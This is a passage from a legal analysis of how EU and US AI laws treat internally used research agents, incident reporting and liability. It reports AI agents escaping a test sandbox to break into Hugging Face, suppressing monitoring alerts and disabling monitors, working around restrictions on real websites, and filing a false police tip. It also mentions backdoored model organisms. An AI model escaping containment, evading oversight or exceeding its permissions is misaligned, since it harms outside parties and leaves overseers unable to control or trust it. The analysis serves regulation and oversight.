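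The hardest word to interpret is "scientific", which the Act does not define. Pistillo acknowledges that it may cover only research in fields such as physics or biology, and not research on AI. Recital 25 gives some guidance by discussing "product-oriented" research separately, which is exempt only until the resulting system or model is put into service or placed on the market. Pistillo concludes that Article 2(6) protects research that is not product-oriented. On this view, a company cannot obtain the exemption by relabeling product development as science.

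Kwon and Casper agree that using AI to speed up commercial model development should not qualify. They cite an earlier version of Pistillo's work for this point, so their agreement is not independent support.

#### The comparison with chemicals law

Pistillo distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research using the definitions in REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on chemicals. REACH defines scientific research as experiments, analysis or chemical research under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. It defines product-oriented research as scientific development related to a product or to the further development of a substance.

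Under the European Chemicals Agency's guidance, laboratory experiments and routine quality control can be scientific research, and improving a production process in a pilot plant or in full-scale production is product-oriented. Conditions are "controlled" if procedures limit people's exposure to the substance, for instance by letting only qualified staff handle it.

Pistillo takes two criteria from these definitions, the scale of the work and its purpose. Scientific AI research would take place on a small scale in a controlled setting, and would not aim to improve AI capabilities, products or the way the company trains models. He gives these examples:

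- Researchers train "model organisms", which are models with a deliberate flaw, in order to study it. In one experiment, they gave models a hidden trigger for bad behaviour and tested whether safety training removed it.
- OpenAI trained models similar to the old GPT-2 with most of their weights forced to zero, which made the internal computations easier to follow. This belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a neural network produces its answers.
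- Google DeepMind and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute built a model that simulates how a fruit fly walks and flies, to learn how brain, body and environment shape behaviour.

He classifies work that makes better use of graphics processors as product-oriented, along with training methods that fix weaknesses in current AI systems. The second example shows that safety work can be product-oriented. An agent might qualify as scientific if it studies why models deceive people, but it would not if it repairs that fault in a chatbot.

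Most work by agents built on M is product-oriented, because the agents help train a model that the company intends to sell. The scale of the work also makes it closer to production than to laboratory research, since thousands of agents have permission to change the company's code.

Pistillo admits that scale is a doubtful criterion for science. The Large Hadron Collider is pure research on an enormous scale, and one of its collaborations listed about 3,000 authors on its paper announcing the Higgs boson. The EU's Human Brain Project was also very large. Advanced AI might support more projects of this size, and the EU's founding treaties commit it to promoting research. The description of scientific research in the EU's data protection law has no limit on scale and includes applied and privately funded work.

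Purpose is no easier to apply, because a company may study a new learning method out of curiosity and use it in a product two years later. Pistillo thinks relying on purpose alone could leave the distinction unclear, and REACH does not specify whether scale or purpose should prevail. If later commercial use removed the exemption, few experiments at a company that sells AI would be sure to keep it. But if only the researcher's intention at the start mattered, a developer could claim the exemption for almost any early work by describing it as science.

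Another weakness of the comparison is that models have no equivalent of REACH's one-tonne limit. That limit is reasonable for chemicals because a smaller quantity usually exposes fewer people. A limit on computing power would not work the same way, because one copy of a dangerous model can do serious harm, and the AI Act contains no such limit for research. REACH is also more lenient towards product-oriented research, which it can exempt from registration for five years after a notification. A court could use the comparison to confirm that the distinction exists in EU law, without adopting REACH's thresholds.

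### What the code of practice covers

The EU's voluntary code of practice deals with research agents more directly than the Act does. As Pistillo points out, Appendix 1.3 of its safety chapter lists the ability to automate AI research and development among the sources of systemic risk. A company that has signed the code must therefore consider this ability when it assesses a model the Act covers, even if it does not sell the model as a research tool.

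Two other provisions concern the Model Report, the detailed safety report that a signatory sends to the AI Office. Measure 7.1 requires the report to describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". If agents built on M spent six months training M's successor before M was released, the report on M would have to describe that work.

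Measure 7.3 requires the report to outline how the company intends to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models or systems. The report could therefore reveal something about a research model that the company never releases. If the company planned to use unreleased agents to improve a model already on sale, it should mention the plan in its report on that model, at least in general terms.

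This information may arrive late. Kwon and Casper note that Model Reports are due only when a company places a model on the market. Until then, the AI Office mainly sees the company's general framework and any reports of serious incidents. If the Commission is right that using a model for essential internal work counts as placing it on the market, the report is due when that work begins. On the own-use reading, a developer could use M to build several other models before it owed a report on M itself.

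The code addresses risk before release for models within the Act's scope. Under Measure 4.2, signatories continue developing or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. But Measure 4.1 lets each company define its own risk tiers and acceptance criteria. Kwon and Casper worry that companies will classify their own offices as a lower-risk setting and apply weaker safeguards there.

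### Assessing agents that keep changing

Research agents have no customers who expect them to behave much the same from week to week. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses an internal system in January, then fine-tunes it every day and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March, the system may be able to do much more, and it may have split into several versions adapted to different jobs. If each change is minor by the company's own criteria, none of them requires a new assessment.

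Their criticism applies to the American laws in particular. The transparency report is a one-off check before deployment, and the summaries of internal-use risk are due at set intervals. EconoTimes reports that, according to OpenAI's figures, the value of the median researcher's agent use rose 62% from September to October. Three months of growth at that rate would multiply it by more than four. One month is too short to establish a trend, but with growth that fast, a summary can soon be out of date.

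The European code ties evaluations and reports to events as well as dates. Kwon and Casper say it calls for new evaluations when computing use or a system's permissions cross set thresholds, and for an updated report when capabilities change materially, for example through access to new tools. They consider this closer to how internal systems develop. But the company decides which changes are material, so a long series of small changes can still go unreported.

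One paper suggests basing duties on what a system does. A system would be covered if the organisation relied on it for important work, if it had access to sensitive infrastructure or if it ran with reduced safeguards. M's agents would meet at least one of these conditions once they could start training runs, whatever the company called the project. Because a regulator would struggle to check these conditions from outside, the paper also considers limits on computing power and continuous records that an inspector could examine.

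There are serious arguments for exempting research. Kwon and Casper accept that an overly broad rule could burden legitimate work and discourage useful experiments. An agent may run hundreds of small tests in a night, too many for anyone to review each one first. A rule based on reduced safeguards would affect safety researchers, because it would cover model organisms, which are dangerous by design. Detailed reports would also contain trade secrets, which could leak to competitors.

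These objections are strong against a duty to get approval for experiments, but weaker against a duty to record how many agents are running, what they may change and who can stop them, since a well-run company needs those records anyway. Binding rules also have some support within the industry. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist called for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown, according to Kahn.

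Enforcement would remain difficult because internal research has no customers who might complain. Kwon and Casper think whistleblowers may be the only reliable source of information about violations. California's whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. As agents take over research, fewer employees may see what happens, and the protection may not cover an engineer who directs a thousand agents.

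## Internal models that act on outside systems

Research agents often need the open internet to read websites, fill in forms, send messages and use other people's online services. The American tests for deployment depend on who gets access to the model, regardless of whom its actions reach. A model that only its developer can use could therefore break into a stranger's computers without counting as deployed under these tests.

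### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks when agents escaped the test environment, which was supposed to be isolated from the internet, and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. About 700 agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), and Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets. At least one of the models was unreleased. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

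Hugging Face believed the agents were looking for the answers to the test. METR, which investigated independently, concluded in August that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test. By both accounts, nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack another company.

Anthropic disclosed a different group of cases on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. A lawsuit by four advocacy groups, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), mentions a false report to the Philadelphia police and the bypassing of a paywall around Georgia's vote counts. Fortune's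 *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) identified the model that contacted the police as Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Whether either incident was deployment

Neither incident was deployment under the third-party test in California, New York and the FRONTIER bill. Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police received what the models sent them, but they could not give the models tasks, and the developers had not offered them access. Even if an escaped agent copied a model's weights to an outside server where a stranger could run them, the developer could argue that it had not made the model available to anyone.

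Conversations with outsiders are harder to classify. Suppose an agent built on M spends a week emailing with a salesman at a chip supplier to negotiate a price. His messages go into M and he reads M's replies, so he arguably uses M. The developer can answer that he is negotiating with the company, which set the agent's task. That is probably enough to count the negotiation as internal use. But if M answers emails sent to a public help address where anyone may ask it anything, the people who write in are using M, and the developer has deployed it.

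Anthropic was already selling Haiku 4.5, so it had made the model available to third parties long before the false tip, and the tip did not change the model's status. Haiku 4.5 is also a small model, and its training may have used fewer than 10^26 operations. If so, SB 53 would not have applied to the incident even if someone had been hurt.

Whether the abandoned use tests would have covered these cases depends on why the company was running the model. OpenAI was evaluating its models, which the June 2025 text of New York's RAISE Act expressly exempted. California's SB 1047 exempted only "reasonable" evaluation, so the state could have argued that testing hacking skills in a poorly isolated environment was unreasonable. Anthropic's cases came from both evaluations and internal use, and both texts would have covered those from the company's ordinary work. The use tests were therefore most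 lenient towards evaluations, which is when developers are most likely to remove a model's safeguards.

Neither incident would have counted as deployment under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. The agents reached outside systems, but the developers did not release, sell or provide access to the models.

### California's four kinds of critical safety incident

Incident reporting doesn't depend on deployment. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services even if only its own staff have used the model. The definition, which Counsel Stack reproduces, covers four kinds of event:

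1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

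OpenAI lost control of its agents in July, but the third category does not apply because the reported harm was to computers and data.

The second category requires harm on a very large scale. The statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the July incident involved both. However, the risk must be one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The state could make only a weak argument that a smaller loss is still "harm" from such a risk, because a risk normally materialises only when the feared event happens.

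SB 53 is less clear about how to count the $1 billion. It defines property as "tangible or intangible", so destroyed data could count. A victim might also claim the fall in its share price after an attack. The U.S. House of Representatives bill excludes "the loss of value of equity".

Only the fourth category can apply when nobody has suffered any harm. The law's exclusion for evaluations applies only to this category, and only if the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception aimed at the developer. KQED's report that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running is therefore too broad. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion probably would not cover an agent that deceived OpenAI's monitors during the test.

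The state would still have to show deception. An agent that hides its activity from a monitor has misled someone, but one that gets through a gap in its test environment has evaded a control without necessarily misleading anyone. The state would also have to show a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, and SB 53 does not specify a baseline for the increase. A developer could argue that an escape revealed a danger the company already knew about. The state could reply that "demonstrates" covers an event that reveals how large the danger is. KQED's conclusion that OpenAI had no duty to report is therefore well supported for the first three categories but open to dispute for the fourth.

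A later discovery at OpenAI fits the fourth category better. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, the company reported in October that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If this happened during ordinary work, the evaluation exclusion does not apply. Suppressing an alert is also close to deception, because it leaves staff believing that nothing is wrong. The main dispute would be over whether catastrophic risk increased.

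Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported either event to the state, because SB 53 keeps incident reports out of public records. The Office of Emergency Services must start publishing anonymised annual summaries of these reports in 2027. Members of the public may also report incidents to the office, so Hugging Face could have reported the event if it met the law's definition of an incident.

#### Deadlines and discovery

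California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it, so a developer with poor monitoring may have a later deadline. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI says it learned of the July attack from Hugging Face days after it happened. Setting the deadline from the date a competent developer would have noticed the incident would remove the advantage of poor monitoring, but the state and the developer would often disagree about that date.

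The injury condition also weakens the 24-hour rule for imminent risks to life. Suppose agents built on M get into a hospital's network and start changing drug doses. If no patient has been hurt yet, the loss of control is not an incident under the third category, so the developer may not have to warn the state within 24 hours unless the agents' conduct also falls within another category. A responsible developer would warn the hospital anyway, but the law should not leave that to the developer's discretion.

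### New York and the FRONTIER bill

New York's amended RAISE Act has the same injury condition for loss of control, so the July incident would not have been reportable there as a loss of control even if the act had been in force.

New York's original text, from June 2025, was much broader. Like SB 1047, it covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this showed an increased risk of critical harm, even without an injury. The Hugging Face break-in is a good example of such behaviour, so both texts would probably have required a report. Legislators dropped this wider incident definition along with the use test, although a law can define deployment by third-party access and still require reports of every serious escape.

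The FRONTIER bill drops the injury condition, so an escape would count even if no one is hurt. It keeps the evaluation exclusion only for deception, so an escape during a test would also count. The table compares the bill with California's law for agents built on M.

| Event | Reportable in California? | Reportable under the FRONTIER bill? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies M's weights, and nobody is hurt | No | Yes |
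| Agents escape from a test and read a stranger's data | Probably not, unless they deceived the developer | Yes |
| Agents work around a restriction and submit a form on a public website | Probably not | Unclear |
| Escaped agents injure one person | Yes | Yes |
| Agents hide dangerous activity from monitors during ordinary research | Yes, if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Yes, on the same condition |
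| Agents deceive staff in a test designed to provoke this, but stay contained | No | No |

The third row is unclear because the bill does not define loss of control. The phrase may mean that the developer can no longer stop or direct the model, in which case an agent that ignores one instruction but stops when an engineer shuts it down would still be under control. It may also cover any action outside the limits the developer set. California's Attorney General seems to use it broadly, since he says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

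On the broad reading, each of those 80 events would have needed its own report within 72 hours. A regulator that received hundreds of reports about minor disobedience might miss a serious one. The bill lets the Under Secretary set report formats and procedures, but it does not clearly allow the Under Secretary to narrow the definition. Congress could instead require prompt reports when an agent affects an outside system, and leave lesser events to the periodic summaries of internal-use risk.

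California's reporting form must ask whether an incident involved internal use, and reports under the bill would also have to state this. New York's office could add the question by rule. If the answer is yes, the state would know that the risk did not come from customers, but not whether the model was being evaluated or doing ordinary work. The difference matters because a company may respond to an incident during an evaluation by building a better test environment, and to one during ordinary work by limiting what its agents can reach.

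The bill would also make developers consider these risks earlier. A large developer's framework would have to cover the decision "whether to internally utilize" a model, while the similar rule in the state laws applies only to using a model "extensively". The framework would also have to explain how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, which the bill defines more broadly to include escapes that hurt nobody.

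### When an American agent reaches a European system

Article 2(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act covers foreign providers and deployers of AI systems if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". Suppose agents built on M run in California and break into a health database in Lyon. The Act's definition of an AI system includes decisions that can influence "virtual environments" as a type of output, so the commands the agents send to the database could count as output.

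It is much less natural to say that anyone in Lyon has "used" that output, because the hospital is the victim of the commands and does not use them. Recital 22, which explains the rule, refers to output "intended to be used in the Union", and M's developer did not intend that. The recital cannot add a condition that the article lacks, but here it supports the ordinary meaning of "used". The Commission's best reply is that the same recital gives protecting people in the Union as one purpose of the rule, and the patients in Lyon need protection whatever the developer intended.

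Article 2(1)(c) may cover a nuisance, such as a false tip, more easily than a serious attack, such as a break-in. If an agent in California submitted a false tip through the Munich police's website, officers there would read it and might act on it. They would be using the agent's output in an ordinary sense, even though the developer had not intended it.

Even if the article applied, M's developer would have only the duties for systems, few of which fit an agent that writes code or takes a hacking test. Article 2(8)'s exclusion for research and testing before market placement might also apply, since an agent that escapes from a simulation is not taking part in a real-world test that its developer planned. Excluded work must comply with other EU law, so the developer could still face claims under data protection law.

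#### People's rights and accidents

Recital 97 exempts internal processes only if they do not affect people's rights. If they do, the Commission treats the model used for them as being on the market. Agents that read patients' records in Lyon affect those patients' rights, so on a literal reading of the Commission's guidelines, the break-in would place M on the market.

That result is hard to accept, because an accident in one experiment would trigger all the duties for models. It makes more sense to look at the process the company chose to run. A process that sends agents to collect personal information from European websites every day affects people's rights by design, but a closed test does not, even if an agent once escapes from it. The developer would still have to deal with the recital's sentence on models with systemic risk, which may remove the exemption.

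If the Act's model duties do apply, they use a broader definition of a serious incident than California's. Under Article 3(49), an incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The break-in at Lyon might qualify as a breach of those obligations even if it hurt no one. Companies that have signed the code of practice must make a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents do not commit it to a view on whether any unreleased model was on the market.

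### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

General laws can apply to an attack even if nobody has deployed the model, but several are poorly suited to such cases. California's data-breach law requires a hacked company to notify the people whose data it held, so the duty could fall on the victim rather than the developer whose agents broke in. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, told KQED that if a foreign state had broken into Hugging Face as OpenAI's agents did, it would likely be a crime under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But that statute punishes people who access a computer intentionally or knowingly, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems.

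California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, used broader laws when he sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. He pleads the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance, which protects rights that a community shares. He seeks orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices, as well as civil penalties, restitution and the surrender of profits from the alleged violations.

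The complaint's caption and the main allegations in its introduction do not cite SB 53. The state could still rely on the statute, because the "unlawful" part of the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff base a claim on breaches of other laws. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. The first allegation would also describe a violation of SB 53 if those policies were part of OpenAI's published safety framework. The second resembles SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Neither theory requires the state to show deployment or a critical safety incident.

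Xinhua reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000, while a single violation of SB 53 can cost $1 million. The state may get more by counting people instead of incidents. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about door-to-door sales under similar penalty rules, California's Supreme Court counted one violation for each person to whom the company had made misrepresentations. Because OpenAI has so many users, this method could produce a very large total.

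The complaint describes the agents' activity as testing and development. They ran on "experimental versions" of OpenAI's models and should have stayed in its research environment. Bonta also attributes their conduct to the company, writing of "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and dismissing talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. He therefore treats the agents as OpenAI's own instruments, which is also why they are not third parties under SB 53.

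Officials in other states have described the event differently. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, about a group of 15 states, describes OpenAI as having "released" an experimental model. No customer had received the model, and a press release is not a legal finding, although "released" would suggest deployment if read literally. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) calls the event a "data breach" and announces a subpoena over OpenAI's safeguards.

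A California statute in force since January 2026, AB 316, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It applies to developers whether or not they have deployed anything. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, so foreseeability could matter more than autonomy. Because the statute refers to harm "to the plaintiff", it would help Hugging Face, if it sued, more clearly than it helps the state.

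OpenAI has not denied that its agents attacked Hugging Face. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from its instructions or goals. According to Xinhua, Bonta alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but disclosed only 27 publicly, and he accuses the company of withholding details after his office served a subpoena on 30 September.

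The advocacy groups' lawsuit names Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies as well as OpenAI, which partly answers the objection about being singled out. It also relies on the Unfair Competition Law but seeks only an injunction. Unlike the Attorney General, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the practices.

Both cases are at an early stage, and the allegations are unproved. California normally gives defendants 30 days after service to respond to a complaint, so OpenAI may not answer the state's complaint until mid-December or later.
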